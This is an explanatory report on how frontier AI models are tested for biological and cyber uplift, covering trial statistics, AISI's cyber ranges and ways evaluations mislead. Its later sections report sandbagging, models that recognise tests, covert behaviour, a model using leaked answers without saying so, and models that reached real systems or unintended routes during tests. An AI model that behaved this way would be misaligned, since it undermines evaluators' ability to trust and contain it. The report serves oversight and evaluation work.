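An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people by randomly assigning each participant to a group that has the model or a comparison group that doesn't, then giving both groups the same task. Random assignment keeps the most skilled or motivated people from ending up in one group. The scoring is blinded, meaning the experts who score the work don't know which group produced it. In a preregistered trial, the researchers also file their main measure of success and planned analysis beforehand, so they can't pick the most striking result afterward.

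The comparison group can normally use the internet, which Anthropic describes as the most easily accessible alternative to a model. In a 2023 classroom exercise, students got potentially dangerous biological information from chatbots, but there was no comparison group. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) criticised this omission because the students might have found as much with a search engine.

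In some trials, participants write a plan that nobody will carry out, and in others they do real laboratory procedures with harmless materials. Planning trials are quicker and cheaper, but experts have to estimate whether each plan would work.

### Planning trials in 2024 and 2025

The research institute RAND published one of the first controlled trials in 2024. It divided 45 people into 15 teams and had them plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. Experts' ratings of the plans' viability did not differ significantly between the two groups. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the p-value as 0.64, meaning that if the models had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least that large 64% of the time. Because people worked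 in teams, RAND had only 15 plans to compare. The models dated from summer 2023 and sometimes refused to help.

In a trial also from 2024, OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave half of the participants GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with the model for the biologists and 0.25 points higher for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. The biologists' larger gain is weak evidence that trained people benefit more from a model. GPT-4 is also now far behind the leading models.

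The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with reporting a human uplift trial. The institute, an advocacy group, apparently did not count OpenAI's older trial.

Anthropic ran a trial before releasing Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The comparison group used the internet, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed list of criteria.

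The comparison group scored 25% on average (± 13 points). People with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with Opus 4 scored 63% (± 13 points). Anthropic calculated uplift by dividing each model group's score by the comparison group's, which gave 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. It had decided that uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that uplift of five or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below both thresholds, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

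That caution was justified, because the groups were too small to distinguish a ratio of 2.53 from one of 2.8. If both averages were wrong by the full 13 points in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 ÷ 12), though errors that large in both groups at once are unlikely. The margins may instead describe how much individual scores varied. The averages would then be more precise, but 2.8 would still be well within the likely range.

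### What a fivefold threshold means

A ratio of success rates doesn't show the starting rate. A rise from 20% to 100% is fivefold, and so is a rise from 0.1% to 0.5%. If 1,000 people attempted a task, the first rise would take the number who succeeded from 200 to 1,000, and the second from one to five. The first model would have removed every obstacle, while 995 people would still fail with the second. Even so, four more successes could matter a great deal if each might kill thousands.

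A high baseline also limits how large the ratio can get. Anthropic's comparison group scored 25%, so even a perfect average with Claude would have been only four times as high, and no model could have reached the fivefold threshold in this trial. Anthropic's alternative trigger was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, no model could have reached it either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. Only the 2.8-fold threshold, equivalent to a score of 70%, could have affected the decision.

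The ratio also compares marks on a plan, not chances of success. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and a planner gets each one right 25% of the time without a model and 63% of the time with it. The chance of getting all ten right would rise from about one in a million to about 1%, a roughly ten-thousandfold increase. But if every plan contained the same fatal mistake, better marks elsewhere would not raise the chance of success. All the participants in Anthropic's trial made critical errors, including those with Opus 4. A board member who reads that uplift was "2.5 times" should ask what the researchers measured and what the comparison group achieved.

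### The eight-week laboratory trial

The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, paid for a much larger trial in a real laboratory. According to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the plan was for novices to attempt a multi-step procedure, half with AI and half with only the internet, and for an independent advisory board to review the findings before publication. The research non-profit Active Site ran the trial in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

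Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave 77 of them internet access and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous content switched off. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. Neither group received instruction in the procedures, so participants had to work out which methods and materials to use. The five tasks represented skills involved in producing a virus, but they used low-risk materials, and the researchers kept them separate so that nobody carried out the whole process.

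The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with AI reducing novices' success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

Less demanding measures mostly favoured the AI group, which did better on four of the five tasks. The biggest difference was in growing cells and keeping them alive, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a gap just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and more of the AI group completed 21 of them. This suggests that AI helped somewhat, but results on different steps are closely linked because a person who fails early rarely reaches the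 later ones. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the preregistered result.

The Forum's members include the companies whose models were used in the study. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board. The researchers consulted both organizations about the design, but neither had authority over it. The researchers filed their analysis plan before learning who had been in which group, which left little room to shape the result.

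The low success rates surprised most specialists. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median prediction was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks with the internet and 27% with AI. The virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%.

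The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. After they learned the results, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 5% succeeded without AI and 25% with it. In that case, their median estimate was 0.7%, slightly more than double the original.

### How many people a trial needs

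Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. Only about 6% succeeded, so the trial was too small to detect anything but a large effect.

Researchers usually want no more than a 5% chance of declaring an effect that isn't there, and at least an 80% chance of detecting one that is. To meet both standards, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

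7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates without and with the model, and 7.85 comes from the two standards. For a rise from 5% to 10%, this gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people per group. The difference between the rates is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

| True success rate without and with the model | Ratio | Extra successes per 1,000 people | People needed per group |
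|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 100% | 5 | 800 | Fewer than 10 |
| 5% and 25% | 5 | 200 | About 50 |
| 5% and 10% | 2 | 50 | About 430 |
| 0.1% and 0.5% | 5 | 4 | About 2,900 |

A trial the size of Active Site's would probably detect a fivefold rise in the success rate from 5% to 25%, but miss one from 0.1% to 0.5%. If the true rates were 5% and 10%, the researchers could expect about four successes in one group and eight in the other, and chance results from a few people could erase that difference.

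Hong and colleagues calculated that they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised novices' success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. They would therefore have missed an effect of that size about two times out of three. They had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 17%.

Smaller laboratory trials provide even weaker evidence. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory to complete a standard three-day procedure. On the first attempt, three of the five people using OpenAI's o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five using only the internet. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. The researchers report that the totals rose to four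 and three after a second attempt, but their description of the individual attempts adds up to only two for the internet group. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed any difference.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such trials should focus on how AI helps or misleads people, because human ability varies too much for conventional significance tests. During preparations, for example, an earlier version of the AI kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Observations like this can guide the design of safeguards, but a developer that has set a numerical threshold still needs an estimate of the size of the uplift.

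### Why the laboratory trial found so little

The simplest explanation is that mid-2025 models gave novices little practical help. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone perform a delicate procedure teaches more than reading instructions. The AI group also became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping. The trial gives this explanation only limited support, since it could easily have missed an effect as large as a doubling.

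The novices may also have used the models badly. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. In reflections published by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's senior authors warned that such trials may underestimate how much a model can help people who have had longer to learn to use it. But participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have improved their results.

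*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the participants' notebooks and chat records, suggests that bad advice held the AI group back. One task began with choosing the right materials and method, which people could do entirely on a computer. The study found that many of the 56 people in the AI group whom Hong and colleagues had recorded as requesting the correct materials had also requested wrong ones, and then used those. Only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Hands-on skill had looked like the main obstacle because only 12 people completed the task, far fewer than the 56 recorded as requesting the correct materials.

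This raises the apparent success rate of the hands-on work from 21% (12 of 56) to as much as 41% (12 of 29). People who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory, so the others might not have succeeded as often even with better advice. Still, the models had failed at the kind of work where they should have been most useful. Rodriguez and colleagues, who worked with SecureBio and RAND, found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes and handled poorly written questions much better. They think a new trial could find more uplift.

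The forecasters expected less change. After seeing the 2025 results, they predicted that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat of the study, and 11% in 2030. Their first predictions had been much too high, and they may have overcorrected.

The trial is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 could not give most beginners these skills within eight weeks. It provides little evidence about whether those models doubled a small chance of success. Its main result is also a poor basis for judging the models of late 2026, because better advice alone could change that result.

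### Other trials published in 2026

Novices gained much more from AI on computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested people with little biology training on difficult questions and coding tasks. Their accuracy rose about 3.5-fold, from about 5% with the internet to more than 17% with AI. The study reports the uplift as an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), which is a large effect even at the low end of the interval.

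Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, ran the largest planning trial. Their 527 participants planned a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack from the viewpoint of a fictional attacker. The biology participants had passed at least one relevant university-level course but had not finished a biology degree. A third of all participants used the unreleased model from the start, a third used only the internet, and the rest wrote a plan with the internet and revised it with the model the next day. Each plan's score combined four to six blinded ratings.

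The researchers counted uplift as material only if the model produced a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scale in both new and revised plans. The model met that standard for radiological attacks but not for the other three kinds. For biology, experts rated 19% of the AI-assisted plans as showing expert-level instruction, so a model can give good explanations without measurably improving people's plans. Amazon then added training and filters aimed at the radiological weakness, and when retested, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

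The finding for biology is reassuring, but it depends on a strict definition under which a model that greatly improved new plans but not revised ones would not have counted. The comparison for revisions, on the other hand, could overstate the model's help. Everyone who revised a plan had the model, so the researchers can't tell how much of any improvement came from having a second day to think.

Most of these trials study novices, but in April 2026 Anthropic reported two trials of Claude Mythos Preview with experts. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's report, describes the participants as biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise. In the first trial they wrote procedures for a virology project, scoring 64% with AI and 37% with the internet alone. According to *RSP Evaluations*, people using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, those using the earlier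 Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6, and nobody produced a complete procedure. People using Opus 4.5, an even older model, made 5.6 errors, fewer than those using Opus 4.6, so differences of about one error may be due to chance.

Participants in the second trial had to write plans for a catastrophic attack. The graders considered none of the plans both credible and greatly improved by the model. A few months later, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it still placed the model below its threshold for new weapons. The company said this judgement was much less clear than for previous models.

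RAND found a similar mix of partial help and eventual failure in a trial of simulated cyberattacks commissioned by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. The trial had 157 participants and ran from September 2025 to January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI made little statistically significant difference to whether people completed a whole attack. On the easiest attack, AI was associated with a completion rate 18 percentage points higher for novices and five points higher for people with technical training. Almost nobody completed the harder ones. Half of the people with AI had requests refused, so the trial tested models with some safeguards working, whereas Active Site had switched the filters off.

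### Fitting trials into release schedules

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million. At the same cost per person, a trial with 430 people in each group would cost nearly $11 million, though the real figure would probably be lower because many costs are fixed. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running, and METR notes that companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release.

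The senior author writing for METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, each covering several models, and using the results to check the faster tests that developers run before every release. A developer could then tighten the safeguards on a hosted model if a later trial showed more uplift than expected. The author accepts that this doesn't work for releases that a developer can't reverse, such as open-weight models, or where the possible harm between trials is too great. Developers would also need to have safeguards ready before a trial shows the need for them, since good ones can take months to build.

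## Testing what a model can do in cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are easier to test than biological attacks because a model can attempt the whole operation on a computer. A tester can have the model attack a simulated company network and see whether it gains control. The tester needs no volunteers, can repeat the attempt many times, and rarely has to ask experts whether it worked.

Models have improved especially fast at cyberattack tasks. Musheno notes for CSIS that developers train models heavily on code and favour skills whose results are easy to check. Tests of those skills therefore go out of date quickly. Testers have moved from short exercises to finding flaws in real software, and then to long attacks on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attack and defence.

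### Short exercises

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a system with a deliberate weakness. The model has to exploit the weakness to retrieve the flag. A computer can mark the result at once. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) chose automated tests early on because it often has only a short time with a model before release, one of its researchers explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*.

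AISI sorts its exercises by the skill a person would need to complete them. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of the apprentice-level tasks, and by the time of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* they completed about half. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

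AISI also uses short exercises to track the pace of improvement. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, known as the model's time horizon. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, the time horizon was 16 minutes. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the leading models' time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI had previously estimated a doubling time of eight months. At the newer rate, the time horizon grows nearly sixfold in a year, compared with nearly threefold at the earlier one.

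Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded even the faster trend. At one doubling every 4.7 months, the thirtyfold increase from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months. Within eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's longest tasks, each estimated to take eight hours or more, on every attempt. This comparison is rough because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at the time.

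Other researchers have found similar rates. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, The Decoder reported. The firm tested ten security professionals for comparison. METR's results for general software tasks imply a doubling about every four months. All three groups use much the same method, though, so any flaw in it would affect all their estimates.

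The human times are one weak point, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks, relied on estimates for the rest, and has few timings for the longest ones. It also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task so that it can compare models over time. The limit makes the newest models look less capable than they are, but without it the tasks are too easy for them, and they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

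### Flaws in real software

A capture-the-flag exercise always has a solution, because someone planted the weakness. Real software may have no flaw that the model could find in the time allowed. Success against real software is therefore stronger evidence of danger than success in an exercise, but failure is harder to interpret.

Such tests are also expensive to build. They need serious flaws that haven't been published, because a model may reproduce published ones from its training data. The head of EquiStamp, a testing company, told the news site Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular benchmark based on unpublished flaws. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* gives the price of one such flaw as $50,000 to $100,000, with the Russian and North Korean governments among the rival bidders. A set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million. The tester would then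 have to either tell the software's makers about the flaws, which would soon make the test obsolete, or leave the makers' customers exposed.

Irregular, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra on individual skills and harder scenarios. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on individual tasks in network attack, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 94%. On finding and exploiting flaws, Astra scored 100% and Sol scored 85%. Irregular concluded that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, and that attackers using it could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. It did not see the model succeed against fully hardened targets, meaning those with thorough protection.

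### The first completed ranges

A real attack can involve dozens of steps across many machines, and a model that performs each step well may still lose track of the overall attack. AISI built a range called The Last Ones to test this. It simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16. The three complete runs raise Mythos Preview's average. In the other seven, it averaged about 18 steps, which is much closer to Opus 4.6's result.

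AISI had a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed there, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the attempt barely tested its skill with industrial ones. By May, AISI had received a newer version of the model, which finished both ranges.

| Reported | Model | Range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
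| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 that finished |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

AISI concluded from the April result only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it access to the network. Nobody was defending the range, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm.

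### The December 2026 test

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the security design. The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and its network has separate parts for office work, administration and research. Its protections include a dedicated computer for administrators, and software that automatically looks for attacks on individual machines.

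Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak path planted for models to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether a model can discover and exploit a way through by itself. The models started with a network connection but no login for the company's systems. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave them no other guidance.

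On AISI's Zero Energy cyber range, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI's chief executive wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

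GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median price, its 12 runs would have cost about $2,000, compared with $1.9 million for Active Site's laboratory trial with novices. The $2,000 excludes the cost of building the range, which AISI can reuse.

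Twelve successes out of 12 are strong evidence that the model succeeds reliably under these conditions, but they don't prove that it always would. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding all 12 times.

Several of the conditions favoured the models. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main ones:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe what an ordinary customer could get the models to do.
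- The range had automatic protection on its machines, but no security staff and no person or AI system responding to the attack.
- A mistake in setting up the network let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outer machines.
- AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked badly with the simulation, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onward.

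The setup mistake removed a stage of the attack, so the result is good evidence of what the models can do after reaching a company's internal network, but weaker evidence that they could get there from outside. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, so the mistake alone can't explain why the newer models succeeded.

### What a range result says about a real network

GPT-6.2 Astra's greater speed only saved money on the range, because Zero Energy has no security team. Speed could decide whether an attack works against a company with a security team, which might catch an intruder partway through. If the team had a 10% chance each hour of noticing the attack and shutting it out, an attack lasting 15.4 hours would escape notice about 20% of the time, and one lasting 42.6 hours only about 1% of the time.

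A low success rate may still be enough for a criminal. Someone who attacked 100 such companies with GPT-6.2 Astra would spend less than $17,000 on model usage and expect to get into about 20 of them. This assumes the model would do as well against those companies as it did on the range, and that the attacker could get past its safeguards.

The estimate also depends on how well a model can avoid detection, which Zero Energy barely tested. Irregular's results suggest that models have improved less at this. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, although the two models were far apart on AISI's range.

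In other ways, real companies are easier targets than Zero Energy. Many run old software that nobody has removed, and their employees make mistakes that an attacker can use. Zorz notes that the range had no real users or leftover systems. It also had none of the cloud services that most organisations now rely on, so it provides little evidence about attacks on those. AISI adds that the models might have done better with a larger budget, better supporting software or human guidance. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

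AISI saw GPT-6 Astra take over a hardened network, while Irregular saw it have no success against fully hardened targets. These findings can both be right, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. A target might have every protection its maker recommends, or, like Zero Energy, a strong design with some protections missing. AISI said its results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical, the company's highest level for cyber ability. A board member comparing such results should ask which protections were running and whether anyone was watching for attacks.

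Sceptics have questioned whether high scores translate into harm. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that some of them had pointed to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests but caused no catastrophe when OpenAI launched it. This is a fair objection to treating a test score as a forecast of harm, but it is weaker evidence about what the models can do, because a lack of attacks may reflect safeguards or criminals who were slow to change their methods.

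The NCSC treated the December result as a reason to act. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". A company can justify installing updates or hiring people to watch its network without knowing the exact chance of an attack.

### Weighing help to defenders against help to attackers

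A model that can find security flaws for attackers can also help defenders find and fix them. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test copy of its own research platform for configuration mistakes. It reported that its staff found and fixed several, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches.

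Software makers now work this way on a very large scale. The NCSC's chief executive said the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. In early November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws. This suggests that AI had helped defenders more than attackers up to then.

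Three weeks later, however, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. None of the weaknesses that attackers were exploiting were new. The organisations in trouble had neglected basic security, and fixes don't help a company that doesn't install them.

David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. An attacker's software gets a clear signal when it succeeds, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defender often can't tell whether an action has worked, and has to act on systems that people are using. A faulty update can shut a company down as thoroughly as an attack. Someone therefore has to consider each step and answer for it (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).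 Chismon's argument applies mainly to AI that changes live systems, because searching for flaws, as AISI did on its test copy, carries much less risk.

Much then depends on who gets a capable model first, and how long they have it before others do. For example, a port might install software updates every three months. If a model helps the software's maker find a flaw that takes a month to fix, the port could remain exposed for up to four months. If attackers get an equally good model after six months, the port will have had the fix for at least two months, but if they get it after three, the port may be exposed to them for a month.

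The real gap is about that size. In August 2026, The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported AISI's finding that open-weight models trailed the best closed models in cyber ability by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months previously. If the gap stays the same, attackers could have an open-weight model as capable as September's GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027, with the open-weight model's safeguards removed.

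A developer that cites benefits to defenders should therefore say which defenders will get the model, how much earlier than attackers, and whether they can install fixes in that time. Banks and large software companies may be able to, but a small hospital with old equipment may not, and fixing flaws at a bank doesn't protect the hospital. Musheno recommends giving defenders access before attackers have it, and warns against restricting cyber-capable models too heavily. This advice makes sense for defenders who can act quickly, but the slowest ones still depend on how long the developer can keep attackers from getting the model.

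### Containing the test

A cyber test can itself cause harm, because the tester gives a capable model attack tools and tells it to break into something. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was one of several such failures. Martin reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer, in most cases by basic means.

The usual precaution is a sandbox, an isolated environment with no route to outside systems. Sandboxes become harder to build as models get better at finding unintended routes. In Zero Energy, models found a connection that nobody meant to leave open, even though specialists had spent months on the network and the NCSC had reviewed its design. The connection was inside the range and AISI reported no escape, but a similar setup mistake at the outer edge of a range could let a model out.

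Isolation also makes a test less realistic. A range with no internet connection is safer, but it can't include the outside cloud services that most companies use. Some developers seem to have chosen realism. When the head of EquiStamp mentioned the cost of buying unpublished flaws, one frontier AI company replied that its model could look for new ones on the open internet. That would save money, but the company would be testing its model on other people's systems without their consent.

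Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that tighter sandboxes, closer monitoring and earlier testing would all help, but none would solve the basic problem of confining something much smarter than the people confining it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that outside testers should start work before training ends, because a model with harmful aims could do damage during training or internal tests. Earlier tests would give a developer more warning about what its sandbox has to withstand. But the model could also escape during any of these tests, so the developer needs to have the sandbox and monitoring ready before the first one.

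## How tests mislead, and what a test report must show

A test can understate a model's abilities or overstate the danger it poses. Few readers of a system card can rerun the tests, because the questions are often private and the developer may never release the version it tested. But readers can still check whether the developer guarded against the common mistakes, because most of them leave some evidence in the published report.

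### Why a model may score too low

The most general cause of misleading results is weak elicitation. A tester can just ask a model questions, or can let it reason step by step, give it tools and train it on similar tasks. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), cites 2023 research in which individual techniques of this kind raised models' scores enough to rival those of much larger models. Attackers can use many of the same techniques. Readers have reason to be wary when a developer mentions "custom" training or prompting without describing it, because they can't judge how hard the developer tried.

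Missing tools have a similar effect. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that the model in one set of cyber tests had a terminal, a code editor and standard security-testing tools. Unless a report lists the tools provided, a reader can't tell whether a model failed because it lacked skill or tools.

Too few attempts can also hide an ability. A model that succeeds 10% of the time looks weak if the tester runs each task once, but it has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The second figure matters more when an attacker can easily check whether an attempt worked. A model can also score lower because it stops early. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a test of exploiting known browser flaws. Mythos 5.1 reached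 an average of 11.8 out of 16 stages in a single attempt, and 12.6 when the software told it to keep trying each time it gave up. A careful report gives the number of runs and the limits on time and computing. On an RNA-design task, for example, Anthropic allowed the model about $50 worth of text, while the human specialists had two to three hours, and their time would cost several times as much.

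Refusals lower a model's score when testers leave them switched on and count them as failures. This may have happened if a report gives no refusal rate, or if a new model scores below an older one for no obvious reason. Training the model not to refuse doesn't always solve the problem, because the extra training can damage the model. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them, so they recommend testing both versions.

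An early checkpoint may be weaker than the model that customers get. Readers should check which version produced each score, but this can be hard to find. Anthropic writes in the summary of its risk tests that it ran them all on the final version of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it says that several scores on tests related to known biological weapons came from an earlier version without safeguards, but it doesn't say which ones.

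### When a model recognises the test

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave better during the test. It might also deliberately do worse on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The weakest models would do so 76% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

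These models were answering a direct question, so the result doesn't show how often they notice a test unprompted or act on what they notice. Some evidence suggests that they do act on it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models behaved covertly more often when researchers suppressed their reasoning about being tested, and less often when researchers introduced such reasoning. Because that experiment concerned misbehaviour, it is weaker evidence that models hide what they can do.

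A reader can check whether the developer looked for sandbagging, and how thoroughly. Anthropic had another model read 500 transcripts from its tests on known biological weapons and 300 from its cyber tests. None scored above one out of ten for signs of sandbagging. Even if that model would have caught every case, samples of this size can't rule out sandbagging rates of up to about 0.6% in the biological weapons tests and 1% in the cyber tests.

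The larger weakness is that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In some conversations, the tool's output suggested that an early version of Mythos 5.1 was treating the exchange as a test, although the model never said so. A developer that counts only a model's remarks about being tested therefore gets a minimum figure for how often the model recognised a test.

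### Why a result may look too alarming

Leaked answers inflate scores. A model may have seen the answers in training, or it may recognise the test and look them up, in which case its score partly measures skill at web research. A model may also use a leaked answer without disclosing it. Mythos 5.1 did so 70.1% of the time in a small sample of programming tasks that Anthropic gave it with the solutions already in the files.

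A reader should ask whether the model had web access and whether the tester held back some questions. SecureBio keeps one set of questions private and compares models' scores on that set with their scores on the rest. A model that does much worse on the private questions has probably seen the others. SecureBio also puts identifiable strings of text in its tests and checks whether any tasks have leaked to the public.

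Some tasks are also easier than the real work. In the browser test, the model receives both a flawed version of the software and the fix, which helps it locate the flaw. An attacker using an unknown flaw would have to find it first. Automatic marking can also be too lenient. Anthropic plans to retire a test on evading DNA suppliers' checks, partly because the marking can pass designs that would not work biologically. The marking may also reject some valid designs.

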